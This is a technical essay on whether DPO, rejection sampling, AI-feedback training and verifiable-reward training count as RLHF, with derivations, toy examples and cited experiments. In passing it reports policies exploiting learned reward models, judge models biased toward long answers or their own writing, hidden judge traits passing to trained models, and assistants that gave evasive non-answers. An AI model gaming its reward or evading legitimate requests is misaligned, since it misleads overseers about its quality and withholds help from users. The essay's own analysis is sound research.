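The derivation has four steps. The first is to solve the RLHF objective for its best policy, π*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by the total, Z(x). The second step turns this around by taking logarithms and solving for the reward. Write ℓ*(y) for an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π* and its probability under the reference model. Then:

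$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward therefore depends on how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference model did, and on a constant for the prompt. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the best policy raised the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.53 and lowered that of A from 0.50 to 0.18. Dividing each new probability by the old one and taking the logarithm gives 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. These differ by 2, as the rewards do. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each gives the rewards themselves, 2 and 0.

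The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. That is very convenient, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. What remains is:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell^*(y_w) - \ell^*(y_l)]\big)$$

Here y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the model in training, whose log-ratios have the subscript θ, and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it implies for the raters' actual choices:

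$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training uses only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like reward-model training, it gives most weight to the pairs that the model gets wrong. In the original experiments, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

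### Same problem, different procedure

On the objective view, DPO has a strong claim to be RLHF. It starts from the same objective, uses the same human labels, and under ideal conditions arrives at the same policy. It also has a reward model of a sort, since β times the log-ratio gives any answer a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Lambert thinks people often miss that DPO is learning a reward model at its core.

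The case against counting DPO as RLHF is that it leaves out most of what RLHF had involved in practice. Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists what is missing: "no reward model, no sampling, no RL loop". The policy generates no answers during training, so nothing corrects bad answers that become likely as it changes. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO also cannot learn from prompts that have no labelled pairs.

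*Direct Preference Optimization* can be cited both for and against counting DPO as RLHF. Its abstract describes DPO as a way to "solve the standard RLHF problem with only a simple classification loss", while its introduction calls DPO a "simple RL-free algorithm". The paper also contrasts DPO with "prior RLHF methods", which could mean that DPO is a new RLHF method or that it isn't one.

Later writers disagree about whether DPO is a form of RLHF. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) refers to "Offline methods for RLHF such as DPO", and Panchenko's blog post *RLHF without RL* describes DPO as optimising the RLHF objective purely by supervised learning. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as avoiding a separate reward model and reinforcement learning "as in RLHF", and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language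 Models* (2025) presents it as an alternative to RLHF. In a footnote to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that DPO is "sometimes also viewed as a form of RLHF", then reserve the name for the two-stage method. That is probably the most useful choice in a paper that compares the two.

The argument for counting this training as RLHF relies heavily on the two methods sharing a solution. It is weaker when they produce different results under realistic conditions, as they often do.

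### Too few labels, and the IPO criticism

The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that even when it doesn't, DPO and RLHF fit the same wrong rewards and still share an optimum, as long as some finite reward function fits the data best.

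The condition that rewards are finite fails when every rater prefers one answer to another, because the Bradley-Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap between the rewards. DPO then keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however large β is, and the KL penalty no longer has any effect.

Such unanimity is common in the data even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and three people label the pair, all three will choose that answer about half the time. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

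A separate reward model has the same infinite target, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its scores stay far below that target, partly because developers regularise its training. Because the scores stay finite, the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the policy a finite target. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, without β. IPO minimises:

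$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and every rater prefers the first, DPO gives the first answer all the probability. IPO gives it 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three answers with a consistent ranking. DPO put all its probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO did not when the penalty was strong. These were toy problems, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

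*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes a slightly better answer as far as a much better one. This is true when each pair has one label, as in most real preference datasets. But when several raters label a pair and disagree, their opposing labels partly cancel, and the best value of h falls to (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share who prefer the first answer. At β = 1, that is 0.40 for a 90% majority and 0.05 for a 55% majority.

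IPO also changes the objective, replacing the Bradley-Terry reward with an answer's average chance of being preferred to answers from a fixed policy. Azar and colleagues note that developers could optimise this objective with ordinary RLHF by using that chance as the reward. IPO therefore relates to this version of the RLHF objective as DPO relates to the usual one.

### Answers that nobody compared

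DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so it can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose that raters compared C with A but never saw B, and that training changes the policy as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | After some DPO training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
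| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 |

C has become less likely, but A has fallen much further, so the gap between their log-ratios is now 1.32. For a label that prefers C to A, with β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24. Most of the probability has gone to B, which does not appear in the data. This policy scores 0.57 on the RLHF objective, worse than the untrained model's 0.70. The DPO loss would be the same if B were gibberish instead of a passable answer.

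More labels on the same pair would not help. Even with unlimited labels, 88% of which prefer C, any policy that makes C about three times as likely as A minimizes the loss, whether it gives B almost no probability or nearly all of it.

IPO has the same gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. In the example, a policy that gives A 15%, B 75% and C 10% has an IPO loss of almost zero. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, using an example with three actions, one of which never appears in the data. Their proof that IPO has a single solution assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can give.

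In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores B even if no rater saw it, and the KL penalty applies whenever the policy writes B. With β at 1 and the correct scores for A and C, the best policy would give B 75% only if the reward model scored it at about 3, well above C. Reward models do make errors like that, so reinforcement learning doesn't rule this out. But the policy's probability for B then follows from a definite score and penalty, whereas under DPO it depends on whatever the network happens to do.

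Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues on how offline methods such as DPO differ from online reinforcement learning. To be sure of finding the best policy, offline methods need data that cover the answers of every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's answers. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, so the policy is unconstrained until training reaches that point.

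It is less clear how often this does damage. Lambert uses a training run of a small model, Olmo 1B, to show that the probability of the preferred answers can fall even as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens, but he says the practical effect is not well known. The original recipe reduces the risk by drawing the pairs from the reference model. Developers, however, often reuse public datasets generated by other models. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends fine-tuning on the preferred answers first.

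### Policies that cannot represent the solution

The derivation also assumes that the policy can set each answer's probability independently, which a language model cannot do because its parameters affect many answers at once.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can go badly wrong even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Their example has three answers, D, E and F, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for D, e^−θ for E and 1 for F, so making D more likely always makes E less likely. The policy starts with θ at 0, which makes all three answers equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons are between D and F.

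People usually prefer D to F, so DPO raises θ. With β at 1, the probability of D rises from 33% to about 67%, and that of E, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, so the training makes the policy worse. A reward model could learn that E is best from the few comparisons that include it, since even a tiny share of unlimited data is enough. Reinforcement learning would then move θ the other way, raising the probability of E to about 67% and the average reward to about 2.42.

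Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as finding the reward function closest to the true rewards among those the policy can express. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true rewards exactly, DPO finds the right answer regardless of these frequencies.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and separate reward models have limits of their own. Shi and colleagues worked out which method wins, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

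| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if the two models can express equivalent functions |

The reward model can realistically be the limiting factor, because developers sometimes use one much smaller than the policy. For example, InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. When the reward model is the limiting factor, training through it discards information that DPO would keep.

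Shi and colleagues found an advantage for RLHF when data is limited, even if both models are good enough. They constructed a task where only a few features affect the reward. A reward model can use this to learn from fewer samples, much as in Yao and colleagues' result. DPO's error is still at least proportional to the total number of features, because expressing the reward through the policy hides the simple structure.

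Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for another, less convincing condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They say the methods are equivalent only if the best policy for the RLHF objective makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. This can fail, as in the A, B and C example with β at 4. People prefer C, but the best policy gives A 41% and C 27% because the strong penalty keeps it close to a reference model that favoured A. C's log-ratio still exceeds A's by 0.5, and multiplying by β gives the true reward gap of 2. DPO with enough data on all the answers would therefore find the same policy.

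Yang and colleagues themselves say that RLHF also prefers the rejected answer in such cases, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. So their result is better understood as a criticism of the objective both methods share. That objective rewards improvement on the reference model, which does not always put the answers in the right order.

### Why a detour through a reward model can still help

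The two methods can also differ when none of these limits obviously applies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* with a theorem headed "RLHF is DPO", which holds when the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy can represent the solution. Much like Panchenko, they also argue that neither the reward model nor the sampling produces new human judgements. The longer route should therefore waste computing.

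Their experiments contradicted this. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and using the same labels. For the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the results better than those of ordinary DPO. The online method also improved a model that had already been through DPO, with no further human labels. When they varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

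Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which suggests that extra samples don't simply make the optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted when all the training summaries came from one model, which is evidence against the idea that reward models benefit mainly from more varied data. When DPO's implicit reward was used to judge summaries, it predicted preferences less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same labels, and it was worse at picking the best of several new summaries.

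The remaining explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every point. If the simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn, a developer can train the reward model first and then use computing power to find a policy that satisfies the rule. DPO has to search directly among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple rule.

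This account predicts that the online method's advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Two experiments used such tasks. In one, summaries were only two words long, and the online method gained about one percentage point at best. In the other, summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a judge would need to know the text that the policy was supposed to write. The online method gained nothing on that task. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging is easier than writing.

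The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning algorithms are necessary, because Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss in the online method too, to keep the comparison fair. The improvement came from the separate reward model and the fresh samples. Those are two of the three things people mention when they say DPO is not RLHF, so omitting them can affect performance as well as procedure. Lambert nevertheless puts DPO only "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in published comparisons, and he considers the starting model and the data far more important than the algorithm.

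### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, Meta's main method for Llama 2 before it added PPO, uses a reward model without the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers fine-tune the language model on whichever of its own answers the reward model scores highest.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the prompt with A, B and C as possible answers. It picks C if C appears at least once, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). It picks B 35% of the time, and A only when all four answers are A, which happens 6% of the time. If fine-tuning reproduces those frequencies, the new policy scores 0.97 on the RLHF objective with β at 1, close to the maximum of 1.03.

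But it is not the exact solution for any β. Rejection sampling uses only the order of the scores, so raising C's reward from 2 to 20 would change nothing, whereas the best policy for the objective would then almost always give C. Rejection sampling also has no KL penalty. The policy stays near the reference model because it learns only from that model's answers, and sampling more answers per prompt lets it move further away.

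A still simpler method is to fine-tune on the answers that raters preferred and ignore the rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* included this as a baseline, and the method did not significantly improve the model's summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows whether each method counts as RLHF under each of the term's three senses.

| Method | Separate reward model | New answers during training | Three-stage procedure | Objective | Broad sense |
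|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | No | Yes, when its assumptions hold | Yes |
| DPO on new answers ranked by a reward model | Yes | Yes | Only if the last stage can use any optimiser | Yes, approximately | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | Only if the last stage can use any optimiser | Approximately | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | No | No | No | No | Yes |

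Neither rejection sampling nor DPO uses reinforcement learning as usually understood, and which is closer to RLHF depends on which of the two narrower senses of the term is used. If RLHF is defined by its procedure, rejection sampling is closer, because it trains a reward model on human comparisons and then uses that model to improve the policy. If RLHF is defined by its objective, there is more reason to include DPO, because its loss is derived directly from that objective.

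## Whether the feedback must come from people

DPO and rejection sampling change how developers use preference labels. Developers can also keep the usual training steps but get the labels from a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Writers disagree about whether RLAIF is a kind of RLHF or an alternative to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it under the heading "RLHF beyond PPO". *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLAIF as extending "the RLHF paradigm", then compares the two as separate methods with different sources of feedback.

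### How a model replaces the rater

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label answers as harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage of training, a model that was already helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random, and to rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt. The revised wifi answer advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

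In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. A judge model received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One of the principles was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to replying "A" and "B", rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them as labels to train a reward model. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

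A probability carries more information than a rater's click. If the judge prefers A with probability p, the reward model's loss for that pair is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 when p is 0.7. With a single human click, p is 1 and the ideal gap is infinite. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. They fixed this by limiting every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the ideal gap at or below 0.41.

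Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless than ones trained with human labels for harm, and the new assistants almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison was not quite fair. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the people who had supplied the earlier human labels had no such instruction. The researchers think those labels rewarded evasiveness, so the result may owe as much to better instructions as to replacing human labels with AI ones.

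People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so about 43% of its data came from people. The first model trained with RLAIF was therefore also trained with RLHF under almost any definition of the term.

### Early comparisons of human and AI feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested full replacement. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then used each to train a much smaller model with a version of REINFORCE. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged its probabilities because models often favour an answer for its position. People then judged the trained models:

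| Measure | Supervised baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared summaries from the two trained models, they preferred each model's summaries half the time. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

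On summaries, the judge agreed with the human label 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement between human raters in the same dataset. However, they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was confident, which presumably made its task easier. Agreement dropped to 63% with the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, but in 68% of comparisons people still preferred summaries from a model trained on that judge's labels to the baseline's.

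The researchers also tried replacing the reward model with the small judge, which scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This raised the win rate from 68% to 74%. The method is nearly the reverse of DPO on human labels, since it uses reinforcement learning but no human feedback.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned how much the feedback step added. Developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 judge pairs of answers for DPO. Sharma and colleagues found that the second step could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but that fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts worked as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the pairs, its feedback added little or nothing.

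The paper illustrates a likely reason with 100 possible answers to one prompt. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's answers can only pick out the best of a mediocre set, so copying the teacher works better.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying this result to human feedback. People often judge answers better than they write them, so their choices can contain information that their written examples lack. But a strong model can write the good answer itself, and comparing two answers may take more compute because the model has to read both. This is a practical reason to distinguish human feedback from AI feedback even when the training code is identical.

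### How far practice has moved

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Lambert writes in the slides for *Lecture 7* that AI feedback "became the default" after early debate about whether it worked. The main reason was cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than a cent. The 100,000 comparisons typical of ChatGPT's time would cost at least $100,000 if people labeled them and less than $1,000 if a model did.

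Collecting human data also takes a team that is ready to use it. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, small by industry standards, in which a supplier delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers usually discard much of the early data, and a team without a working training pipeline may get little from the rest. New teams therefore tend to use AI labels or a ready-made reward model.

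UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels, helped make DPO popular. Its creators had a model rate several answers to each prompt, then paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, two early DPO models, learned from AI feedback, so their training used no reinforcement learning, and the DPO step used no human judgements. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preference data for training models. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

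People remain necessary, though. Lambert cites two studies from 2025 in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Whether an AI judge passes on human feedback

If a judge learned from human preferences, its labels could count as indirect human feedback. Ordinary RLHF already works somewhat like this, because a reward model scores most of the answers and no person reads them. Bai and colleagues make this point. People also influence the judge by writing its principles, and Lee and colleagues chose their judge's prompt by checking which wording produced labels that best matched human ones.

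However, the judges in the two early experiments had learned less from human preferences than this argument assumes. Bai and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model with no preference training, and used an RLHF-trained one only when they wanted written reasoning. Lee and colleagues' judges had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. The judges' ability to recognize good answers must have come mostly from human writing. If learning from human writing makes a judge's labels human feedback, then pretraining is human feedback too, and the term excludes almost nothing.

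AI judges also make different mistakes from human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If human raters each independently pick the better answer 65% of the time, a majority of nine will pick it about 83% of the time. But if a judge model always picks the longer answer, asking it nine times changes nothing, and the trained model will learn to write longer answers. Models also tend to rate their own writing above that of other models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge's hidden traits can pass to the trained model through the judge's scores.

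Counting AI labels as human feedback therefore treats human influence as if it were feedback. In the broad sense of RLHF, feedback is a person's reaction to what the model did. With an AI judge, nobody has to react to the answers. If people changed their minds about which answers were good, the labels would stay the same until someone rewrote the principles or retrained the judge. So pure RLAIF falls outside the broad sense, unless "feedback" includes any overseer's evaluations, as Shlegeris proposed. It does fit the definition of RLHF as an objective.

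### Rewards without a judge

For some tasks, developers need neither a person nor a preference model to judge the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way. For a maths problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it ran the model's code on tests. The model got a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

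R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Most writers call training on automatically checked answers reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and treat it as separate from RLHF. The reward measures whether the answer is right, which may differ from whether people like it. It is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. People still choose the problems and write the tests, but they do so before the model answers.

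If RLHF is defined by its objective, R1-Zero's training was RLHF, because it maximised a reward minus a KL penalty. One technical difference is that DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to where it started. People use a different name for this training, though, because it used no human feedback.

Some rewards are harder to classify because they reflect a human preference but don't use human feedback on any answer. The later R1 model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks but made its reasoning easier for people to read.

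Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. In an example from Lambert, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the first request. DPO can train a model on this pair as it would on a human choice, although nobody has compared the poems.

Rubrics fall between RLAIF and verifiable rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a judge model uses to score the answers. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request to a museum curator for five obscure artefacts. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and includes engaging language among its criteria. A program could count the artefacts, but a person or a model has to judge the language.

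Models can write the criteria too. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared a small model's rubrics with human-curated ones, using each set to guide other models in revising their writing. The small model's rubrics matched the human rubrics' scores with one writing model and beat them by 0.022 and 0.026 with two others, reaching 0.846 and 0.864. The experiment tested only revisions, so it does not show that the small model's rubrics would do equally well as rewards in training.

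### Where human preferences enter recent models

According to *Tulu 3* (2024), early post-training followed the InstructGPT recipe, and developers later moved to more rounds, more algorithms and a mix of human and synthetic data. The table compares InstructGPT with three later recipes, with some figures taken from Lambert.

| Recipe | Example answers | Preference judgements | Verifiable rewards |
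|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 13,000, from contractors | People's rankings for about 33,000 prompts | None |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About 1 million, mostly from models | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Thousands at first, later about 800,000 | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness, with labels from a model | Used in both reinforcement learning stages |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | A separate set for each specialist model | Rubric-based scores from the policy itself, with few human annotations | Used for tasks that are easy to check |

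The Tülu 3 recipe keeps a large preference stage, which mainly makes the model better at conversation. Lambert calls the recipe fully open but says no open model has fully open human preference data, so most of the recipe's million preference labels presumably came from models rather than people.

DeepSeek-R1's developers introduced preference rewards late in training. They first trained the model on checkable problems, then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of which were general queries. A second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and they used preference rewards only in the last 400 because using them for longer risked letting the policy exploit the reward model.

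*DeepSeek-R1* describes these reward models as capturing "human preferences", but the labels for helpfulness came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. It judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised. The developers averaged the four results and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

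*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) associates RLHF with extensive human annotation and a reward model that outputs a single score, and says that DeepSeek's developers stopped using such reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The developers say this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

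They trained more than ten specialist models in this way, then combined them into one through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes an answer, and the specialists act as teachers, each giving its own probability for every token. If a teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the student gets a positive signal of log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. The objective resembles RLHF's with the reward removed and the teacher in place of the reference model. At this stage, human preferences can reach the final model only through the specialists.

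Other developers still buy human comparisons. According to Lambert, NVIDIA mixes human preference data from the company Scale AI with feedback from models, including for its Nemotron Nano 3. He says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels for the latest models as a whole.

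## What the loose term costs in research comparisons

A method reported to beat "RLHF" has beaten one training run, or at most a few. Each run's result depends on the choice of algorithm, preference data, reward model, batch size and many other settings. If the run was poor, readers may dismiss every method called RLHF. If the new method was trained on better data, the paper may attribute the improvement from the data to the algorithm. If the paper omits these choices, nobody can repeat the run to check the result.

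### A poor run that stands for a whole family

By early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO to train ChatGPT and Claude, but many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether this was because academic researchers had run PPO badly.

Their clearest test used APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B on example solutions and then trained it with PPO, giving a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. They started with a basic version of PPO and added three changes one after another. Advantage normalisation puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. The last change slowly updates the reference model towards the policy instead of keeping it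 frozen. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

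Basic PPO cut the model's score on introductory problems by more than half. A researcher who stopped there and labelled the row "RLHF" would have reported that RLHF makes a programming model much worse, even though the method in the last row could equally be called RLHF. Model size also mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the full recipe scored 29.4%, against 30.0% for fine-tuning alone.

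The results were different for dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers and scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training. Fine-tuning alone scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, basic PPO 0.706 and the full recipe 0.718. Even basic PPO beat DPO by 0.095, and the extra techniques added only 0.012. Bad PPO runs can therefore explain some of PPO's poor reputation, but how much depends heavily on the task.

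The study's DPO results deserve the same suspicion. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the model trained with fine-tuning alone solved 15.2% of problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and wrote many meaningless code snippets. Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO fails on challenging tasks, but a score of zero looks more like a collapsed run than a fair measure of what DPO can do. The programming experiments also used no human feedback, though Xu and colleagues call them RLHF testbeds. Their most striking evidence about RLHF therefore comes from experiments that used what most people would now call verifiable rewards.

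DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but they matter just as much. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β, then rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination scored about 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO's whole gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below that model.

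Researchers also cannot safely copy good settings from elsewhere. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best combination changed with the size of the model and with the preference data. Choosing the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked badly, and for the smallest model it selected the combination that scored worst on chat benchmarks. Someone who tunes a new method carefully but takes the baseline's settings from an older paper therefore biases the comparison in the new method's favor, probably unintentionally. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a baseline an experimental control and recommends tuning it with at least as much care and computing as the new method.

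When researchers have followed that advice, many reported advantages have disappeared. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven other direct alignment methods. Two of these, ORPO and ASFT, normally merge supervised fine-tuning with preference training and have no β, so the researchers gave both a separate fine-tuning stage and a β to tune. The main comparisons used Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. The researchers repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

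*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reached a similar result by instead holding everything except the algorithm constant. It compared DPO with 19 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school maths problems five times with each method. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, scored 11.5 percentage points lower than DPO.

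Holding every setting constant can also create a weak baseline. Dividing by length makes the differences between answers much smaller, so SimPO needs a larger β to compensate, but the study lists a β of only 0.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned SimPO with β values from 2 to 10 and several learning rates, and its average gain over 11 benchmarks was only about one point smaller than DPO's. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the small β probably accounts for much of the 11.5-point gap.

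### Gains that come from the data

Preference data can change a result as much as settings can. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The model trained with PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for DPO from the same starting model. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the dataset before using DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though the model became somewhat less helpful. PPO's lead in safety therefore ranged from about 44 points to about 4, depending on how the researchers prepared DPO's data and starting model.

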